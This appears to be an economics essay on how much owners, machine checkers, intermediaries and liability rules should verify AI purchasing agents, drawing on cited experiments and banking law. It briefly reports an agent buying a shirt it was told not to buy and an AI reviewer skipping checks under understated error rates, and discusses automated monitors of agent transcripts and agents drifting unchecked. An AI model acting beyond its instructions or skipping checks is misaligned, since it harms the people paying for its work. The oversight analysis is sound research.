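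*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,501 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw the probability of its being true according to GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements marked 70 percent were true. Participants could also search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of a further $20.

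People put in less effort when the AI's rating was more certain, spending about 40 percent less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it rated at even odds. In a second round with 2,000 people, showing the AI's probabilities cut the average time from about 48 seconds to 45. Nearly all of that reduction came from statements with confident ratings, and people spent only about one second less on those with uncertain ratings. This is close to what rational inattention predicts, which is that people put effort where it is most useful.

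The lost effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right using only what they found out for themselves. That rate fell by 0.1 percentage points overall, which could be chance, and by 2.7 points on statements the AI was confident were false. Seeing the AI's probabilities still raised accuracy from 68.9 to 72.3 percent.

The larger problem was again that people overruled the AI too often. When it was confident, they would have done better to agree with it. They gave too much weight to their own findings, and correcting this would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their slight distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Accuracy was highest, at 74.9 percent, when the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest.

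Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probabilities | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
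| Share of statements left to people in the best arrangement | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The better AI scores 13 points higher when working alone, but raises the joint result by nearly nine. People who made every final decision improved slightly on GPT-4o's results, but would make Sol's worse. These are predictions from the 2024 responses, and people who knew they had a better AI might behave differently.

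The two experiments are good evidence that people look less closely when an AI seems more reliable, but not that a better AI produces worse joint decisions. Only Dell'Acqua's confidence-weighted score supports the second claim, and Agarwal and colleagues found that more certain AI advice came with more accurate decisions. The results may differ partly because recruiters knew only how accurate the AI was on average, while fact-checkers knew when it was unsure.

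In the account by Wharton Human AI Research, Moehring describes a study of hundreds of radiologists that found no average gain from giving them an AI that outperformed about three-quarters of them. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and forgot that it often used the same information they did. Moehring suggests that a slightly less accurate AI trained on different information could sometimes help more. That is a reason to give up some accuracy even when the people using the AI make a full effort.

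Except for the recruiters whose AI was always right, people in the two experiments worked with an AI that made far more errors than a good purchasing agent does. We can therefore learn little from the results about how people would check an agent that was wrong once in 200 orders. But the results do show a problem that the bonus calculations left out by assuming that the clerk never spoils a good order. Suppose the small firm's clerk catches half of the bad orders but also changes one good order in a hundred to a wrong one. If the agent gets 2 percent of orders wrong, the clerk prevents ten mistakes per thousand orders and causes about ten. If the agent gets 0.5 percent wrong, the clerk prevents two or three and still causes about ten, so the firm would do better without the checks even if the clerk worked for free.

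## Delegating more spending and checking it by machine

A firm whose agent becomes cheaper and more reliable will probably give it more to buy. Suppose the small firm starts with an agent that diverges on 5 percent of orders, and lets it place 50 orders a month, averaging $40 each. The owner looks at them as closely as is optimal in the rational-inattention model with λ at $10. Later the agent diverges on only 0.3 percent of orders and places 1,000 a month, and the owner has stopped looking at them.

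| | 5% agent | 0.3% agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a month | 50 | 1,000 |
| Undetected per thousand | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Undetected a month | 0.26 | 3 |
| Undetected loss per dollar spent | 0.53 cents | 0.30 cents |
| Checking cost plus losses, a month | $69 | $120 |
| Checking cost plus losses, per dollar spent | 3.4 cents | 0.3 cents |

The undetected rate falls by more than 40 percent, but the undetected total rises elevenfold because the firm places 20 times as many orders. The firm also loses less of each dollar it spends, and delegating more orders can benefit it greatly even as the total grows. Each extra order costs it 12 cents in expected losses, so delegating one is worthwhile if it saves more than 18 seconds of the owner's time, at the earlier rate of 40 cents a minute.

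### Cheaper agents and better agents

The undetected total grows whenever volume rises by a larger factor than the undetected rate falls. A more reliable agent pushes the two in opposite directions. Suppose each delegated order costs the firm f in fees and time spent explaining what it wants, plus the expected loss pL, and nobody checks. Suppose also that a 1 percent fall in this cost leads the firm to delegate ε percent more orders. A small improvement in the agent then raises the undetected total only if

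ε · pL/(f + pL) > 1

With the 0.3 percent agent, pL is 12 cents, so if f is 50 cents, ε would have to be above 5, a very strong response to a lower cost. With a 2 percent agent, pL is 80 cents and ε would only have to be above 1.6, because mistakes make up more of the cost.

A fall in the agent's price, f, leads the firm to delegate more orders but, unlike a gain in reliability, doesn't make any of them safer. If ε is 1 and f halves to 25 cents, the firm would delegate about 1,680 orders instead of 1,000, and about five bad ones would go through instead of three. Once agents are reliable, lower prices are therefore more likely than further gains in reliability to increase the number of undetected bad orders.

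### When attention becomes more expensive

More orders can also raise λ, because they all take up the same person's time. By the formula for a, doubling λ from $10 to $20 raises the share of bad orders the owner tolerates among those she approves from 0.61 to 2.76 percent. If 2 percent of the agent's orders are bad, she would stop looking and miss 20 bad orders per thousand instead of 5.9.

How far λ rises depends on how easily she can find more attention. Suppose her attention is fixed at what she now gives 1,000 orders from the 2 percent agent, and the firm doubles the number of orders. She then looks at each order less closely, as she would choose to if λ were about $12.60. The undetected rate nearly doubles, to 11.5 per thousand, and the monthly total nearly quadruples, from about 6 to 23. If she could hire equally good help at the old price, λ would stay at $10 and the total would only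 double.

A higher λ makes no difference with the 0.3 percent agent, since she already leaves its orders unchecked. It therefore does the most harm when agents are only moderately reliable and checks still catch many bad orders.

Software companies already show signs of this shortage. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, quote Anthropic as reporting that sessions of its AI model Claude spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for checking the results, so the queue moves to the reviewers. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, writes that reviewers were scarce in large codebases even before agents began proposing changes.

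Companies have responded by having people read only a tiny part of what agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people therefore read 0.0001 percent of the activity or less, which they consider a serious weakness in oversight. But the percentage doesn't measure how much goes wrong unnoticed. People could find more problems in 50 well-chosen transcripts than in 50,000 random ones, though they won't see a problem the monitors miss if they read only flagged transcripts.

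### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They arrange tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1). In the short version of their model, having an agent do task i costs

i/K

where K combines computing power and reusable knowledge. Having a person verify the result costs

wt/S

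where w is the verifier's wage, S is the verifier's experience, and t is the time until the truth about the outcome comes out. Somebody will discover a wrong cartridge within weeks, but may not discover that an insurance policy was unsuitable until there is a fire. The wait counts as a cost because the verifier remains answerable for the outcome throughout.

Firms automate a task if the agent's cost is below w, and they verify it if verification costs less than a budget B. The share of tasks that meet both conditions is the *verifiable share*, s. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone, where agents work unchecked. The hidden cost of that work is

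X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)A

where A is the amount of work agents do, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how well their behaviour matches what people want. For the small firm, 1 − τ is the divergence rate, 1 − s is the share of orders that nobody checks, and A is the number of orders. The 0.3 percent agent gives 0.003 × 1 × 1,000, the same three bad orders as before. X is thus the undetected total, provided that checks never fail.

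Several of the model's results follow from its definitions. As K grows, agents become the cheaper choice for every task, while the share of tasks that people can afford to verify depends on w, t, S and B. If those stay fixed, the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify must widen. This conclusion is largely built into the assumptions, because K appears in the cost of doing a task but not in the cost of verifying it.

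Some evidence supports that assumption when people do the checking. In tests with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Lijo points out that having an expert review every draft limits the speedup to 3.6 times, however good the drafts are.

Catalini and colleagues also derive a decline in experience (S). People build experience through routine work and simulated practice, and lose it over time. If agents take over the routine work and nobody pays for more practice, S falls and verification becomes more expensive. They call this the "missing junior loop" because automation removes the jobs in which future experts learn. The direction of the effect follows from the model's assumptions, but the model gives no estimate of its size.

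Their most pessimistic result concerns τ. They assume that human oversight, T, improves it, while the gap between doing and verifying, G, wears it down at a speed η. It then settles at

T/(T + ηG)

If ηG is 0.1, for example, τ settles at 50 percent when T is 0.1 and at 83 percent when T is 0.5. The formula is derived from the assumption that agents drift away from people's wishes in proportion to the gap. That assumption would suit an agent that its developer keeps retraining on unchecked work. But a fixed model does not get worse at ordering paper when its orders go unchecked, and in the earlier purchase models a better agent has a higher τ. Without the drift, X grows only if volume grows faster than the agent improves. Catalini and colleagues take wages, the verification budget and the growth of K as given in these derivations, and they do not estimate the model from data.

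They also find that the best verification budget rises with the amount of work agents do, although it falls as τ improves. It rises with volume because some verification spending covers all the work at once. Suppose the small firm could pay $200 a month for a program that catches half of all bad orders. With 1,000 orders from the 0.3 percent agent, the program would save $60 a month, so the firm should not buy it. With 5,000 orders, it would save $300 and cut the number of undetected bad orders from 15 to 7.5. Greater volume lowers the cost per order of this kind of check, but it makes the owner's own attention scarcer.

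### What a machine check costs

AI also makes checking cheaper, which is the best reason to doubt that undetected spending will grow. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), 23,652 AI reviews of research papers cost about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each. If the small firm could fully check an order for 5.8 cents, the checking threshold would fall from 2.5 percent to about 0.15 percent. The firm would then check all 1,000 orders from the 0.3 percent agent for $58, which would prevent $120 of losses and reduce the undetected total from three to zero.

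*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human code review has already stopped being worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours reviewing code. As AI reviewers find more of the defects, human reviewers have fewer left to find but take as long as before.

The same work describes AI reviews as instantaneous, but thorough ones take longer. Anthropic sells a service in which several agents examine a proposed change to a program and then test each other's findings. A review takes 20 minutes on average, according to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, and costs $15 to $25, according to daily.dev's *Code Review for Claude Code*. If 0.3 percent of changes contained a serious mistake, a $20 review would pay for itself only if each mistake cost more than about $6,700. A mistake in a payment system may cost that much, but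 a mistake in an order for printer cartridges would not.

Within Anthropic, the service raised the share of changes that received substantive comments from 16 to 54 percent, and engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of its findings as wrong. These are good results, but they measure false alarms and give little evidence of how many defects the agents missed.

A cheap check can also be a poor one. The cheapest reviewer in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* produced 2,700 reviews for $1 and rated 99 percent of the papers worth at least a weak acceptance. Another model, at about 3 cents a review, gave that rating to 7 percent of the same papers, so the two cannot both be good judges of which papers to accept.

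Acting on a review may cost more than the review itself. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured the total cost of having "critic" agents comment on another agent's work. With one critic and one round of comments, the agent reached 62.7 percent accuracy at 47 cents a trial. Differences in cost between the arrangements came mainly from the agent's own work. Gathering comments from several critics before one revision avoids restarting the agent after each round.

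### An AI reviewer that checks everything or nothing

A cheap AI reviewer may still skip the checking. Lijo's reviewer of financial briefs often did so when its instructions understated the drafter's error rate. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up company accounts one line at a time. According to its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed mistake would lose 10 hours, so nine lookups would save time on average if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained a mistake.

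In 96 percent of these reviews, the reviewer made either all nine lookups or none. When its instructions gave the error rate as 2 percent, it made no lookups in three out of four reviews. At 5 percent, it made all nine in 54 percent of reviews, and at 10 percent or more, it always made all nine.

This is close to the best policy when the only option is a full check that takes a fixed amount of time, but partial checks were also useful here. In a separate test with planted mistakes, one lookup caught 32 percent of them, three caught 48 percent, and nine caught them all. At a 2 percent error rate, one lookup would have been better than none or nine by less than a minute per brief. At 5 percent, it would have saved about four minutes.

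An AI reviewer that switches in this way could produce the same jump in undetected divergence as the all-or-nothing owner. The firm can prevent this because it writes the reviewer's instructions. A machine lookup costs far less than three minutes of a person's time, so instructions that stated the true cost would make the reviewer check at much lower error rates. The firm could also leave out the drafter's record. In another part of the experiment, the reviewer had no information about the drafter's accuracy and checked every line of all 20 drafts.

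A larger model reviewed 140 briefs written by a small model and found nothing to correct, since the small model had made no mistakes of its own. This arrangement cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. At the stakes given in the instructions, the firm could have done without the review.

Doubling the cost is a weak argument against machine review in general, though, when the amounts are this small. The experiment's 540 sessions came to $9.27 at list prices, or less than two cents each. If a mistake costs $40, a two-cent check that always worked would pay for itself at any divergence rate above 0.05 percent. For small purchases, the number of mistakes the checker catches therefore matters most.

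### Mistakes that the agent and the checker share

Suppose the purchasing agent and an AI checker are each wrong 8 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss only 8 percent of the agent's mistakes, but it would miss many more if both tended to make mistakes on the same orders.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this tendency by having AI models choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two models are each wrong 8 percent of the time, this correlation means that when one errs, the other also errs about 60 percent of the time.

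Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges n correlated ones are worth as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models, with a correlation of 0.21, are worth about 3.5. These figures measure the amount of statistical evidence, and do not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

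Errors shared by the agent and the checker could change the small firm's decision. If a 5.8-cent checker missed 60 percent of the mistakes made by the agent with a 0.3 percent error rate, checking 1,000 orders would cost $58 and save only $48. A checker that missed 8 percent would save $110. Each needless query would reduce the savings from either checker by $4.

The obvious remedy is to buy the checker from a different company. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much a checker raised the share of accepted answers that were right. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from another model in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from a different family. Stronger models were more likely to approve wrong answers from their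 own family. Lu and colleagues suspect that the newest models they tested gained little from checking their own answers because they had already done so while solving the problem.

But among the best models, the choice of company may matter less. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. Lu and colleagues had used openly available models, most of them much weaker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) helps to reconcile the two results by showing that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were individually more accurate. As agents and checkers both improve, they may therefore become less useful as checks on each other, although each makes fewer mistakes.

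A weaker checker is more independent but queries more good orders. The correlation between leading and smaller models was only 0.07. By the same arithmetic, a small model that is wrong 34 percent of the time would miss about 45 percent of a leading model's mistakes, which is better than 60 percent. But it would also query about a third of the good orders, at a cost of more than $1,300 per thousand. A cheaper kind of judge does not guarantee independence either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised model designed for fast judgements.

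Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested self-checking directly with six small models that answered questions about medical images. The models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers. To see whether the models were simply lenient, Jin and colleagues also gave each one the other models' wrong answers without naming the source. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced it itself. Purchases are usually easier to check than medical scans, and the models were far from the best available, so a good purchasing agent should do better.

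Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because it repeated a compatible error in 79 percent of cases. A narrower question worked better. When a second attempt produced a different answer, the researchers had the model identify one visible feature that distinguished the two, then look for that feature without seeing either answer. This caught 24 percent of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12 percent of the right ones. For a cartridge order, the equivalent would be to ask which printer models the packaging lists, instead of whether the order looks right.

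Looking up an independent fact is better still. Lijo's reviewer corrected the figure in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed a mistake. Lijo had planted those mistakes, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewer would share mistakes the drafter made on its own. A checker that consults the firm's list of printers does not have to rely on the agent's belief about which cartridge fits. Comparing the opinions of several AI models is a poor substitute because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains, a mistake that they all make consistently leaves no contradiction to find.

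### Trusting the machine too much

Catalini and colleagues represent shared errors by multiplying the speed of drift by a penalty they assume is much larger than one. The measurements confirm that AI models share errors, but they do not establish such a penalty. A checker that misses 60 percent of the agent's mistakes still catches the other 40 percent, so adding it can increase undetected divergence only if the owner responds by checking less herself or delegating more.

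An owner who buys a machine checker might well stop looking at orders herself. Suppose an agent gets 5 percent of 1,000 orders wrong. When the owner looks for herself, she misses about five of the 50 bad orders, and the total cost is $1,378. She then buys the 5.8-cent checker, believing that it catches 92 percent of mistakes. That would leave only 0.4 percent of orders bad, too few to make looking worthwhile, so she stops. If the checker actually catches 40 percent, 30 bad orders go through.

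Even so, her total cost falls to $1,258, not counting the checker's needless queries, because she saves so much attention. If she knew the checker's true catch rate, she would keep looking at the orders it approved. She would miss between five and six bad orders, and her total cost would be a little over $1,000. Her mistaken trust in the checker costs her about $240 per thousand orders and lets more than five times as many bad orders go undetected.

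Somebody must also act on what the checker finds. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs in which several AI agents had worked together. In 72 percent of them, evidence against the error was in the record before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the researchers chose only failed runs, these figures leave out errors that agents caught and repaired. Still, they are a good reason for a firm to have its checker hold a suspect payment rather than only log a warning.

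## Many owners using one agent, and who bears the loss

A popular agent makes the same mistakes for everyone who uses it. An owner who discovers a mistake can help all the other owners, but she puts in all the effort of looking for it herself.

Suppose 10 million households use the same shopping agent, and there is a 10 percent chance that it favours certain shops in a way that costs each household $6 a year. A $200 study would show whether it does, and publishing the result would get any bias fixed. The study is worth 60 cents a year to one household and $6 million a year to all of them. No household will spend $200 to save 60 cents, so nobody does the study, although it would return 30,000 times its cost in a year. Economists call the result of such a study a *public good*, because one household can use it without reducing its benefit to the others, including those who paid nothing.

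The earlier models give the best amount of checking for a single owner. When many households use the same agent, each makes the right choice for itself, but together they are worse off than they could be. If 334 households paid 60 cents each, they could cover the cost of a study, but each would do better to let the others pay. A company that spent 334 times as much as a household would pay for the whole study itself, though it might then keep the result secret and ask the vendor for a private correction.

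A household also has too little data to find the bias, so it could read every order carefully and never notice. Suppose it places 100 orders a year, so the bias adds 6 cents to each, and the gap between the price paid and the best price available has a standard deviation of a dollar. Those 6 cents would equal twice the standard error only after about 1,100 orders. One household places that many in 11 years, and 10 million households together place them in about 35 seconds. At 18 cents per price comparison, checking 1,100 orders accounts for the $200 cost of the study.

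### Shareholders who look elsewhere

Shareholders in a large company have the same problem, since anyone who monitors the managers does it for all the others. Big investors such as pension funds have more at stake, but they hold shares in many companies.

Kempf, Manconi and Spalt (2017), in *Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions*, studied what managers do when a company's investors are busy with something else. Attention can't be observed directly, so they looked for quarters in which share prices in some other industry rose or fell sharply. A company whose investors also held a lot of shares in that industry probably got less attention from them than a similar company whose investors held none. The measure seems to work, since companies with distracted investors faced fewer questions on earnings calls and fewer investor proposals at shareholder meetings, according to Manconi (2016),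 in a summary also called *Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions*.

When investor distraction rose by one standard deviation, the probability that a company would make an acquisition rose by 29 percent, for example from 10 percent to about 13 percent. The extra deals were mostly in unrelated lines of business, which tend to suit managers better than shareholders. Three years after a deal, buyers with distracted investors had abnormal returns of nearly −10 percent, against about −4 percent for other buyers, judging by a chart described in Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #65*. Chief executives were also more likely to receive suspiciously well-timed share options when investors were distracted, and less likely to lose their jobs after bad results.

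The pattern of deals and options suggests that managers served their own interests while investors were distracted, rather than easing off or being kept in check by boards. Lenders seem to expect harm too. In *Institutional Investor Attention, Agency Conflicts, and the Cost of Debt*, El Ghoul et al. find that companies with distracted shareholders pay more to borrow, mainly because some investors hold both the shares and the debt and can see the distraction firsthand.

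Attending to a crisis elsewhere can be the best use of investors' time, so these investors need not have made a mistake. A fixed AI model would not respond to its owners' distraction as these managers did, but its vendor might if usage data showed that hardly anyone opened their order summaries.

### One monitor for everyone

Instead of each watching a little, owners could have one body watch for all of them. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, explained banks in this way. If n lenders have money in the same company, delegating the monitoring pays when

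k + D ≤ min(S, nk)

Here k is the cost of monitoring the company once, S is what monitoring saves, and D is the cost of making sure the monitor does its job. The right-hand side is the cost of going without monitoring or of having every lender monitor separately, whichever is lower.

*Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond 1996) describes a company that borrows $1 million from 10,000 people, who lend $100 each. Its project will bring in $1.4 million with a probability of 80 percent and $1 million otherwise, but only the company sees which outcome occurs. Finding out would cost a lender $200, more than any of them has at stake, so the lenders can only demand a fixed sum and shut the company down if it pays less. One time in five, this destroys a project worth $1 million, an average loss of $200,000, so the lenders have to charge about 31 percent interest.

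A bank could monitor a company for $200 and avoid closing it when it really has only $1 million. But depositors can't see whether the bank monitors, so they have to discipline the bank in the same way, by closing it if it doesn't pay what it promised. A bank with one loan would fail whenever that loan went bad, and nobody would gain. With two unrelated loans, the good one can cover the loss on the bad one. The bank fails only if both go bad, which happens 4 percent of the time, and the interest rate falls to about 19 percent.

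Keeping this banker honest costs about $101,000 a loan, of which $40,000 comes from bank failures and $61,000 is the profit the banker must earn to have a reason to monitor. (Diamond's own total is $140,800, because he does not divide the cost of failure between the two loans.) As the bank adds unrelated loans, its chance of failure and D both shrink towards zero. Diamond warns that this is too optimistic, because real borrowers tend to default together.

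A testing organisation could monitor agents for their owners, as the bank monitors borrowers for its depositors. Owners would not see whether it had run its tests, and would find out only if a bias came to light later. Suppose it vouches for 100 unrelated agents, each with a 10 percent chance of being biased. About ten will be biased, so an organisation that tested nothing is almost certain to be exposed. If everybody uses the same model, the organisation is like a bank with a single loan, even if there are ten million copies, because they all share any bias the model has. There is then a 90 percent chance that there is no bias to find, in which case owners could not tell a tester that did no work from a diligent one.

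Owners could make up for a low chance of exposure with a large penalty. If a tester that skips a $200 study has a 10 percent chance of being exposed, it must stand to lose at least $2,000 for the study to be worth doing. This minimum is the cost of the study divided by the chance of exposure, the same k/p as the clerk's bonus. Most organisations could put up $2,000, but a $2 million study would require a $20 million penalty, which few could cover. Using agents from several vendors would help less than the number of vendors suggests, because leading models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes.

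One advantage of a shared model is that a single study covers everyone who uses it, whereas unrelated agents would each need their own study.

### Who might do the checking

Card networks see purchases made by many vendors' agents. Umoh reports in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that Mastercard's network spans 3.7 billion accounts. Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, says the key is to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. A network gains when people trust agents enough to pay through them, so it has a reason to exclude agents that anger cardholders, but much less reason to expose agents whose bias no cardholder notices.

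Networks also lack part of the evidence. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has a valid order, the vendor has the instruction and the payment service has the charge, but no record connects the charge to the instruction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol fills part of this gap with a signed record of what the user asked for and approved. Wagman points out that a signature cannot prove that the agent understood the user's preferences or was free of outside incentives.

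Consumer groups have interests closer to those of owners, and could pool their members' orders to find small biases. A group with a thousand members could easily pay for the $200 study, but would struggle to finance a $2 million one because anybody could use the published result without joining.

Governments can pay for studies out of taxes, which avoids that problem, and can compel companies to keep records. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. It would also direct the federal standards agency, NIST, to find or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require evidence that links the records of different companies. Officials also lose no money when they miss a bias, and a public body is more likely to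 face pressure over one ruined holiday than over a loss of 50 cents a month for everybody.

Insurers lose money when they miss a flaw in an agent. But an insurer that covered all 10 million users of the biased agent would owe either nothing or $60 million. If the same users were spread evenly over 100 unrelated agents, the average bill would still be $6 million, and a reserve of $12 million would cover it more than 99.9 percent of the time. An insurer of one popular model therefore needs about five times the reserve, which gives it strong reasons both to study the model first and to refuse to cover it.

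According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI.

### How quickly an owner has to report a loss

When an owner decides whether to check, L is only the part of the loss she bears herself. A refund from the bank or the vendor lowers L, so she has less reason to check.

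In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation E limits what consumers can lose when someone takes money electronically from their accounts without authority, for instance with a stolen debit card. (It does not protect business accounts, so the small firm could not use it.) The limits in eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the government's online text, depend on when the consumer tells the bank:

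| When she reports | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that her card or code is missing | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | No limit on what goes missing after the 60 days and before she reports |

For the higher amounts, the bank has to show that a prompt report would have prevented the later losses.

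The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives an example in which a thief steals a card on Monday and the owner notices that day but doesn't report it until Friday. The owner owes $500 if the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, but $150 if the amounts are reversed, because an earlier report could have prevented only the Thursday theft.

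A consumer's carelessness doesn't increase her liability, even if she writes her PIN on the card. The two-day period starts only when she learns of the loss, which by itself would favour people who never check their statements, but the 60-day rule gives them a reason to check. Suppose someone without her card takes $40 a month from her account. If she reports it within 60 days of the first statement that shows it, she loses nothing, so checking every two months protects her as well as checking every day. If she ignores her statements for a year, about nine of the 12 withdrawals fall after the deadline, and she can lose $360.

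Many cardholders have even less at stake. Visa and Mastercard require banks to offer a form of "zero liability" for unauthorized transfers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers*, and the more generous terms apply.

Cheques come under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states enact, and its section 4-406 penalises carelessness. The Hawaii State Legislature's version, *Customer's duty to discover and report unauthorized signature or alteration*, requires a bank's customer to examine statements reasonably promptly. After a reasonable time of at most 30 days, a customer who has not done so cannot recover losses from further forgeries by the same person. If the bank was also careless, the two share the loss according to how much each contributed to it. After a year the customer has no claim, however careful she was.

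The official comments on an earlier version, which had a 14-day limit, justify it by explaining that a forger who goes unnoticed can forge again, and that prompt reading of the statement is one of the best ways to prevent this. Regulation E's 60-day rule follows the same logic. Both rules work for a loss an owner can see on a statement, but neither would lead her to discover an extra 6 cents on a plausible price.

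### When the agent had permission

Regulation E's limits cover only unauthorized transfers, and a wrong purchase by an agent will seldom be one. An unauthorized transfer is one made by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit (GPO 2014). The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave her card or code, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this exclusion to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. If she lends a colleague her debit card for a $20 lunch and he buys a $400 laptop, she bears the $400 loss.

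Software may not fit that comparison exactly, because Regulation E (as reproduced at Lexaris) defines a person as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. But this gap probably doesn't help the owner. If the agent is only her tool, she bought the cartridge herself. If the vendor bought it, she gave access to an organization, which counts as a person. Either way she pays for the wrong cartridge, and reporting it quickly protects her only against later purchases.

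She has a better case if a criminal takes over the agent, because a transfer by someone who obtained her card or code through fraud counts as unauthorized. But 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citibank's new terms hold customers responsible even if their agent is hacked. Such a term may be unenforceable, because Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized transfers and no agreement can raise those limits. The outcome would depend on whether a court treated the hacked agent's transfers as unauthorized.

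Wells Fargo changed its terms on November 24, 2026. It now treats an AI agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" and makes customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents (Faisal 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). Several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants (Colliander 2026, *Bankerna*).

These terms may not last. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The same panel noted that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing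 an agent's purchase, so an owner's L can depend on which card she gave the agent.

### Whom each rule gives a reason to look

Wagman suggests giving the loss to whichever party can prevent it at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar when it made the party that had not adopted chip cards bear certain losses from counterfeits. With purchasing agents, that party depends on the mistake. Only the vendor can easily find and fix a bias that all its customers share, but the small firm is better placed to prevent a mistake about which printer it owns.

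A single rule for every mistake therefore weakens one kind of checking or the other. The table shows what happens when the owner and the vendor divide each loss, with the biased shopping agent in the middle columns and the small firm's $1 check and $40 loss in the last:

| Owner's share of the loss | Study's value to one owner | Study's value to the vendor | Owner checks orders if the agent's divergence rate is above |
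|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0.60 | $0 | 2.5% |
| Half | $0.30 | $3 million | 5% |
| None | $0 | $6 million | Never |

(The vendor's column leaves out any customers it would lose if the bias came to light.)

Nobody has enough at stake to pay for the study when owners bear all the losses, as under Wells Fargo's terms. If the vendor bears them instead, it will pay for the study, but owners will stop checking their orders. With an agent that diverges on 5 percent of orders, a thousand unchecked orders lose $2,000, which the small firm could have prevented by spending $1,000 on checking. An owner entitled to a full refund might also blame the agent for a purchase she simply regretted.

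A cap on the owner's loss, like the $50 in Regulation E, would be a reasonable compromise for many purchases. She would still bear the whole $40 for a wrong cartridge and check as before. For a $400 laptop her loss would fall to $50, so she would check only if the agent got more than 2 percent of laptops wrong, up from 0.25 percent. The vendor would bear the other $350, which gives it a reason to be careful with expensive orders. But a cap would do nothing about the shared bias, because the $6 a year it costs her is far below $50.

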